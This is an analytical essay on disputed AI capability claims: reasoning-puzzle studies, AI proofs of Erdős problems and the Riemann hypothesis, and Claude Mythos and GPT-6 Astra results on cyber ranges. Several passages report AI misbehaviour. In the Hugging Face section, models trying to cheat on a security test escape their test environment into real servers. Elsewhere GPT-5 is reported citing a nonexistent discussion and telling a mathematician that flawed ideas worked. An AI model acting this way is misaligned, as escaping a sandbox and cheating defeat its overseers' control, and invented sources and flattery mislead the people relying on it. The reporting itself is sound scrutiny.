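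The error rate may rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues found that models that didn't write out their reasoning made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, but reasoning models largely avoided this. Apple's researchers removed randomness by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed. That rules out unlucky token choices as the main cause, but errors could still build up, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness. A build-up of errors also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles.

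The models' failure to improve when given the procedure is weaker evidence against them than Mirzadeh suggested. If they had already learned how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, supplying the procedure would not help. Shojaee and colleagues later repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the procedure they supplied tries each possible move and backs up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

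### What a claim of inability needs

A system's performance in a particular test can fall short of its ability, which is what it could do under suitable conditions. A failure therefore shows a lack of ability only if the test conditions were good enough. For example, we learn little about a pianist's ability from hearing them play badly on a broken piano.

Elicitation is the effort to create good conditions for a model, including clear instructions, enough tokens, repeated attempts and, where the question allows it, tools or a scaffold. Apple did some of this by allowing many attempts and supplying a procedure. Other researchers went much further with the same puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built around language models that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It also reports that models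 working alone succeed with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate falls to zero. Both results are correct because the system was designed to prevent errors, while the models working alone had to solve the puzzle in a single answer.

One way to build such a system is to split the task into separate moves. *LEAD*, a study from March 2026, put the winning strategy in the prompt and compared several ways of dividing the work. In the most extreme version, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position, so it never has to read a long record of its own earlier work. Splitting doesn't always help, as Gemini's failures at eight disks show.

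Showing that models cannot reason also requires solvable puzzles and a fair comparison with people. Apple's larger River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and Apple tested no people. A fair test of the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi would give people the same written rules, let them write as much as they liked without touching any disks, and fail them for one illegal move in the 255 required. Many would fail. Marcus acknowledges that many people go wrong with eight disks, but replies that we invented computers to do better than that, and that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability.

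That is a reasonable standard for a useful machine, but a machine judged by it should be allowed to run a program, as a person would. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools because they wanted to test understanding, and they compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. If the test is meant to measure understanding, the comparison with people matters, because few of us would say that someone who slips on the fortieth move of a tedious puzzle cannot reason. The study met neither standard, though critics who cited it as proof that models do not reason needed it to meet both.

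Even a perfect test of these puzzles would not fully measure "reasoning". GPQA has the same problem of construct validity.

### Newer models on similar puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. The models had to answer without running code. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable on River Crossing as the puzzles grew. On the Tower of Hanoi, all the models solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at the fourth. Checker Jumping was harder, and every model eventually failed, though GPT-5 Pro lasted longest. The paper doesn't give its difficulty levels as numbers of disks or checkers, so the results can't be compared directly with Apple's.

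Utsho and colleagues assume that real reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would collapse suddenly. But by their own formula, the chance of completing a solution of L moves is pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting each move right. If the solution doubles in length at each level, even a careful solver with a small error rate will seem to collapse. Badly designed tasks can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Rubik's Cube prompt included the turns that had scrambled the cube, so a model could solve it by undoing them in reverse order.

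*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on 21 logic puzzles. On ten of them, the model solved all 50 trivial examples but only four of the 50 hard ones. Between the normal and hard levels, it wrote less on six of the ten puzzles and more on the other four, so the drop in effort that Apple noticed still occurs, but not on every puzzle. All four hard successes were on Solo, a form of sudoku. GPT-5 also solved every normal Solo example but none of the five easy ones, so testing only the easy level would have suggested that it could not do sudoku.

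The models in these tests date from 2025, and AI companies have released much stronger ones since. The evidence shows that the collapse also happens in models Apple did not choose, and that the point where it happens varies with the model and the puzzle. It does not show a fixed limit, and the claim that language models cannot reason at all is hard to reconcile with their later proofs of open problems in mathematics.

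A narrower version of Apple's finding still holds. When the reasoning models of early 2025 had to write out every move without tools, they became unreliable on long puzzles well before they reached their output limits. A model that succeeds on a short example may therefore still fail on a long one. Anyone who needs a model to follow an exact procedure for hundreds of steps should test it at that length, or ask it to write a program and check that the program works.

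## OpenAI's claims about unsolved mathematics problems

In October 2025, an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. By January 2026, a newer model had solved a problem from the same list that nobody seems to have solved before. Verifying such claims requires checking both that the proof is correct and that it is new.

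### Ten problems "listed as open"

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered a cash prize for a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them on a website in 2023. Bloom labelled a problem "open" if he did not know of a solution, so the label could be wrong if he had missed a paper containing one.

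The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to look for such papers. When he entered one of the Erdős problems, it gave him a reference to a solution. He contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they found solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American.

Sellke's post said the ten problems were "listed as open", which was true. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply, which called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted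 the mistake. They withdrew the claim that the solutions were new, but the references were real.

Some of the criticism was wrong too. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But Sawhney had asked the model for references and received one, and it was Weil who presented other people's solutions as GPT-5's.

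### Why the search was still useful

An old solution is hard to find when its author used different words for the same idea. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) gives Problem 515 as an example. A 1984 paper contains the solution, but it mentions neither Erdős nor his problem, and the problem centres on a formula that is hard to type into a search engine. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that notes the connection on page 27.

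The solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper did not mention it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a paper on a slightly different question and added the easy step needed to answer Erdős's.

Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao and others then began posting failed searches on the website. If searches with several models find no solution, the problem is more likely to be open. This is only weak evidence, because a model can have learned a proof without being able to identify its source.

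Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 how few checks a certain kind of error-correcting code needs. It first gave several faulty arguments for a wrong answer and cited a nonexistent online discussion in which one of the two had supposedly asked the same question. When they challenged it, GPT-5 produced an elegant, correct proof of part of the answer, and they worked out the rest themselves. They were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon of Princeton had published the same result almost three years earlier, with exactly the proof that GPT-5 had given them. A fresh query to GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper, but by then they already knew about it.

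### The first new solutions

Kevin Barreto, now a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They found that the model made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problems seem easier. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333, describing it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto wrote that he had now fallen for this twice, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

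By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others. They used GPT-5.2 Pro to find the proof and Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to check its logic. This time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Erdős had misstated the problem, however, and users of Bloom's website had made one important contribution by working out what he meant only a few months before. Tao thought this helped explain the lack of an earlier solution, though people did find similar results that used similar methods.

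This was a real first, but a small one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Problem 728 as minor and within reach of known methods. It adds that Problem 397, which AI also solved that January, turned out to be a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

The same confusion affected more systematic searches. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom had labelled open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight old ones that the model found, while Quanta Magazine counts four and nine. Both counts total 13, but 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include existing solutions and nobody had established that all 700 problems were really open.

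Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, was more significant. Price got a solution by asking one copy of a chatbot for a proof, giving the proof to a fresh copy to criticise, and repeating this until the argument seemed to work. He did not know enough mathematics to judge the result, so Barreto helped him find people who did. Tao and several other established mathematicians co-authored the resulting paper with them in May 2026. Having specialists among the authors makes an overlooked earlier solution less likely, though not impossible.

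On 20 May OpenAI announced a much more significant result. Its internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so the literature was very unlikely to contain a counterexample that everyone had missed. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics far from the problem. Nine leading mathematicians checked the proof, commented on it and wrote a simpler version, and others improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related methods to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

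Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. In November 2025 he wrote in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that language models were not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem. Six months later, he wrote that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to a top journal "without any hesitation".

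### 722 manuscripts and 4,000 problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten more results, from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the company's explanation that people turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. OpenAI disclosed the cost of finding the solutions, but Willison (2026) noticed that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon account, passed on a rumour that there had been about 500, which would make the success rate about 2 per cent. Even if every proof is correct, ten selected successes, like an edited demonstration, do not show how often the model fails.

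The August results also led to a dispute about academic standards, described in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to a paper.

OpenAI disclosed more about its next release. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9 per cent led to a solution or progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63 per cent of the 372 fully solved, or about 6 per cent of all the problems it tried.

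Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts average computing use at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts used as much, the company would have used about 32 hours of computing for each problem on which it reported a result. That would still be very little computing for problems that specialists had failed to solve for years.

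| Test or release | Problems tried | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 or 5 apparently new solutions | Under 1% |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Not given at release | 10 results | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 solutions | 3% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | Solutions or progress on 372 | 9% |

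The rows are not directly comparable because the problems and budgets differ. The fourth comes from an independent test that fixed both in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each problem. Bloom had chosen the problems for their interest and difficulty. A company cannot improve its score by choosing which successes to announce. The low score also shows how much of Erdős's list a leading model still could not solve when working alone on a modest budget.

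Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on it. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the edge of mathematics. The three withdrawals were a small share of the 722 manuscripts, but so soon after publication they mainly reflected the errors that were quickest to find. An error does more damage when other papers depend on the flawed result. The release's answer to the famous question of whether any procedure can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions relied on two other new results from the same batch.

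Although OpenAI had published the number of problems it attempted, Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that "We know nothing about the failure rate." His complaint about the method was better founded, because the company released its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Other people asked what use the theorems were. Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical application, but expected that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would eventually find some.

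### What a proof checker checks

About 45 per cent of the October papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) uses Lean to check his own research and explains that new proofs can draw on Mathlib, a large library of checked results that mathematicians have built.

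A Lean proof starts from definitions. Suppose the theorem is that two even numbers always add up to an even number, and "even" means "equal to 2 times some whole number". The proof takes two even numbers, 2j and 2k, and offers j + k as the whole number that the definition requires. Lean then has to confirm that:

2j + 2k = 2(j + k)

A small core program, the kernel, accepts each step only if the step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or results the kernel has already accepted. One invalid step makes the whole proof fail, however convincing it sounds. This is a much stricter test than asking a second chatbot whether the proof is correct.

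The check itself can still go wrong in a few ways. The author may have left a gap, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", or assumed an extra axiom, so people have to look for both. The kernel can also contain a bug, and it has had at least one. Very large proofs are also hard to run. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes the 13 million lines of code in which Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Compiling them took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

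The more common danger is a correct proof of the wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. But a model told to prove or disprove it could disprove it in one line, and a careless company could then announce that its model had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

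Only a person who knows both Lean and the subject can tell whether the formal statement matches the intended one. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always proved the main result, and anyone who assumed so because a paper came with Lean code was reading too much into it.

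Some statements are so long that checking them takes a lot of work. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines of code, which AI also wrote, and Xena reported no known claim that anyone had checked them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof works, since a badly garbled version would probably be false and therefore impossible to prove.

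Lean cannot check whether a result is new, so it would accept a proof of Problem 397 whether or not Chinese pupils had seen the question in 2012. To find out, people have to search the literature and ask specialists, and for an obscure problem even a thorough search may miss earlier work. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of such results, therefore describes its list as evidence of what people claim to have solved rather than a count of open problems AI has solved.

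### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

A solution to a famous enough unsolved problem is certain to be new. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's "non-trivial" zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero apart from one well-understood set, lie on a single line. The closer the zeros are to that line, the closer the number of primes below a given size must be to its predicted value. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a proof.

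OpenAI's October release included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that a wide strip on either side of the critical line contains no zeros near its outer edges. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof, which he had found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof was therefore a joint discovery, unlike the results OpenAI obtained from a single prompt.

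Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published a four-page note rather than a conventional paper, and released the proof itself only as about 17 million lines of Lean code. On the first day, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to check the formal statement. That took much less work than reading the proof, because Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared their "full confidence" in the proof, in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, although mathematicians may need years to understand why it is true.

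The news site GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that OpenAI followed with six papers, dated 4 December 2026, in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous stretching and bending must also match it smoothly, without creases. According to GeekRadar, the model constructed "exotic" spheres that match the ordinary one continuously but never smoothly, and Lean has checked the main result. The original Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003, is a different question.

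### From proofs to other work

These results rule out the strongest claims about what AI cannot do, such as the claim that it can only retrieve or recombine published answers. A model disproved a conjecture that most specialists believed, using tools that nobody had successfully applied to it. By late 2026 the best models could, at least sometimes, do original mathematics at the highest level.

Bloom told Physics World that AI seems to do much better at some kinds of mathematics than others, and Erdős's problems fall mostly in areas that suit language models. Producing a proof is also only part of a mathematician's work. Wouter van Doorn, one of the most active users of Bloom's website, thinks AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is, but that his own versions of its proofs are simpler, more general and easier to read. Bloom worries about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI writes and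 checks but no human ever reads.

Marcus raised the possibility that OpenAI's system exploits the fact that computers can check proofs, and has "no generality whatsoever" beyond that. "No generality" is too strong a description of the leading models, which also do well in law and programming. But his point about checking is worth taking seriously, because a computer can check a proof, like most of METR's tasks, far more easily than a business plan or a medical opinion.

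Gowers found in 2025 that, even within mathematics, GPT-5 did better on some tasks than others. It solved his well-defined questions in seconds, but when he gave it a rough idea, it tended to respond that the idea worked and supply details that failed under scrutiny. GPT-5 is an older model, but the more recent tests by CRUX and METR also found that models did worse when they had to choose a research direction or design a useful test.

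Checking matters because the success rate is only 9 per cent. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, solves 90 and writes a plausible wrong answer to each of the other 910. A reader who accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones would pass 90 correct answers and 91 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers would be wrong. The real proportion depends on how often the model reports that it failed instead of giving a wrong answer, and counting its successes is not enough to work that out.

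## Claude Mythos and the charge that warnings of danger are advertising

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics replied that such a warning is also an advertisement. A security claim can be harder to check than a mathematical proof, which can come with code that anyone can verify, because publishing the evidence may help attackers. Independent tests have since shown that leading models can break into simulated company networks on their own. There is less evidence so far for the damage that Anthropic predicted.

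### From the pause letter to *The AI Con*

The critics argue that warning of a product's danger makes it seem powerful, which benefits the companies that sell it because investors and customers want powerful technology. They conclude that people should discount the warnings.

Versions of this argument appeared within days of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Emily Bender called the letter AI hype. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it helped the companies its signers wanted to restrain. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, had coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts the sellers' exaggerations and presents them as threats.

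The charge that warnings are advertising doesn't fit the pause letter well, because many of its best-known signers were academics with no model to sell, and OpenAI's leaders did not sign it. Elon Musk did sign, while he was setting up a competitor to OpenAI. The charge better fits a May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

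In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the argument to the whole debate about AI's future. They think people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both overestimate its power, and that both distract the public from harm that automated systems already do. This version of the argument also applies to sincere warnings, which can impress investors as much as cynical ones.

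The claim that companies gain from warnings is only partly true. Warnings can also frighten customers and invite regulation, and a company that holds a model back loses sales. But suspicion had a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

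### What a motive to exaggerate can show

How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real. In the language of probability:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real / chance of a warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance (odds of 3 to 7) that a model is dangerous. A scrupulous company might warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Its warning multiplies the odds by nine and raises the reader's estimate to 79 per cent. A company that enjoys the attention might warn just as often when the danger is real, but 60 per cent of the time when it isn't. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises the estimate to 39 per cent.

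If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the reader's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. A motive to exaggerate can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence, but it does not make the danger less likely. It makes sense to discount the warnings and look for other evidence, but not to assume that they are false.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company predicted that such abilities would soon spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

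Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It offered up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations. Before selling models of this strength more widely, it planned to develop safeguards that could block dangerous requests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later explained that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to combine flaws into a complete attack, rather than just find them.

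The company stood to benefit in several ways. It set a price for partners who used up their free credits, and some of those partners were among the world's largest software buyers. In the announcement, the company also argued that the United States and its allies had to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would benefit an American AI company.

Anthropic published its evidence the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described flaws that programmers had since fixed, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Unknown flaws make a good test because a model can't have memorised the answer. The researchers also reported that Mythos had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had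 done this twice in several hundred attempts.

They reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but pointed out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

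The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is harder to check, because over 99 per cent of them were still unfixed, so Anthropic could not safely describe them. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of cases, and were within one level of it in 98 per cent. This is a good result, but Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most serious, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

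For some of the secret findings, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Changing a single letter of the document produces a different code, and in practice nobody can write a second document that matches an existing code. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can recalculate its code and confirm that the company had written it by April. Carlini and colleagues promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Publishing hashes is a sensible way to make secret claims checkable, but it can't show that a flaw is serious or that thousands of others exist.

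### The critics' case

Some critics objected that commentators were repeating Anthropic's announcement as fact, when companies publish such documents mainly to attract customers and investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The critics suggested that Mythos might not have been ready for release, in which case Anthropic would have lost little by holding it back and gained a good deal of publicity. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, a blog post from Airbus's security business, complained of the "usual industry fanfare" and urged security staff to look past the marketing to the burden that such tools would put on them.

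The critics' best point was about Firefox. Anthropic tested Mythos on an imitation of the browser that lacked some of its important defences. Mythos fully succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts, but nearly always by using the same two flaws, which the browser's programmers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent. The comparison with Opus 4.6 still shows a large improvement, but the 72 per cent figure is not the rate at which Mythos could break into an up-to-date copy of Firefox.

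The critics also cited an analysis in which much smaller, freely available models found many of the same flaws. This detracts less from Mythos if the small models were given the relevant passage than if they had to search whole programs. It is also a poor reason for complacency, because keeping Mythos off the market offers less protection if anyone can download a model that finds these flaws.

Defenders of Anthropic replied that few companies win business customers by telling them that a product is dangerous. They added that Anthropic also discloses mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover, which is hard to explain as advertising. They accused the critics of holding optimistic claims to a higher standard than pessimistic ones. These points are fair, but they concern Anthropic's character, and arguing about that would not show outsiders what Mythos could do.

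The dispute also mixed doubts about the model's ability with doubts about the consequences. Mythos could be as good as Anthropic claimed without causing a wave of attacks if programmers used it to fix flaws before attackers exploited them. And even if Anthropic had exaggerated, attacks could still rise sharply, because criminals can do a lot of damage with cheaper models.

### The first independent tests

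The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, had early access to Mythos. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute's job was to measure the model's ability, not to judge Anthropic's motives. The institute had been running similar tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. It has interests too, since it relies on companies for early access and exists to study AI's risks. But it doesn't sell a model, and it reported what Mythos failed to do.

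The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which was a set of short exercises where a model has to find and use a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

The other was a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to work through from beginning to end. The institute's range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

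Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Completing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of improvement.

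Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that the institute's results backed up Anthropic's claims. The results supported the claim that Mythos was a marked advance on earlier models at attacking computer systems, but the institute's tests did not check the thousands of flaws. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

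Rival company OpenAI soon had a similar model, which makes it harder to dismiss the ability as one firm's sales pitch. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model, scored 71.4 per cent on the institute's expert exercises, slightly ahead of Mythos.

### The December test

The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

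| | The Last Ones, April | Zero Energy, December |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra |
| Complete successes | 3 of 10 attempts | 12 of 12, and 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Weak route left on purpose | Yes | No |
| Automated defences | None | Yes, but not a full set |
| Security staff fighting back | None | None |
| Starting access | Inside the network, by design | More than intended, because of a setup error |

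GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which cost about $50. Reporting the best run is less misleading here than in a demonstration video, because the institute also published the typical figures and the model succeeded in all 12. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this range is probably higher.

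The institute gave the models a goal and no further help. They formed theories about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, though the institute thinks the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

The institute had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, so the test measured what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want fewer restrictions.

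The setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in first. They still had no login details, but they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is weak evidence that they could get in from outside. The head start probably doesn't explain the whole success, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately.

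*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several other differences from a real company. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. Some differences made the test harder than a real attack, since a larger network offers more ways in, and a human expert or a bigger budget could have helped the models. The institute describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

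The institute believes the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on the company's own scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is close to what happened on Zero Energy. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

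The evidence for that second ability is weaker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a security company that had also helped build some of the UK institute's exercises. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 per cent, but neither solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Real networks with people defending them

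Neither of the institute's ranges had anyone watching for intruders. A real attacker has to avoid notice, and a move that worked on the ranges might set off an alarm on a bank's network.

An accident in July 2026 provides some evidence that AI models can break into a real company's systems and that the company can detect and stop them. OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a security test got out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already identified and contained the attack by the time OpenAI got in touch. GPT-6 Astra was not involved, so the incident doesn't show how well Hugging Face would have defended itself against a stronger model.

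Tom's Hardware expected some people to call even this a marketing stunt. That claim would be hard to believe, because the victim had discovered the attack on its own. It is more reasonable to suspect that companies disclose only what suits them. Outside researchers told Scientific American that they could not fully assess how the failure happened unless OpenAI released more information.

The Hugging Face case was one of several. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. Nobody has yet published a controlled test of a leading model against a large network with an alert security team, so it is unknown how often such an attack would succeed.

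### Whether the predicted attacks have come

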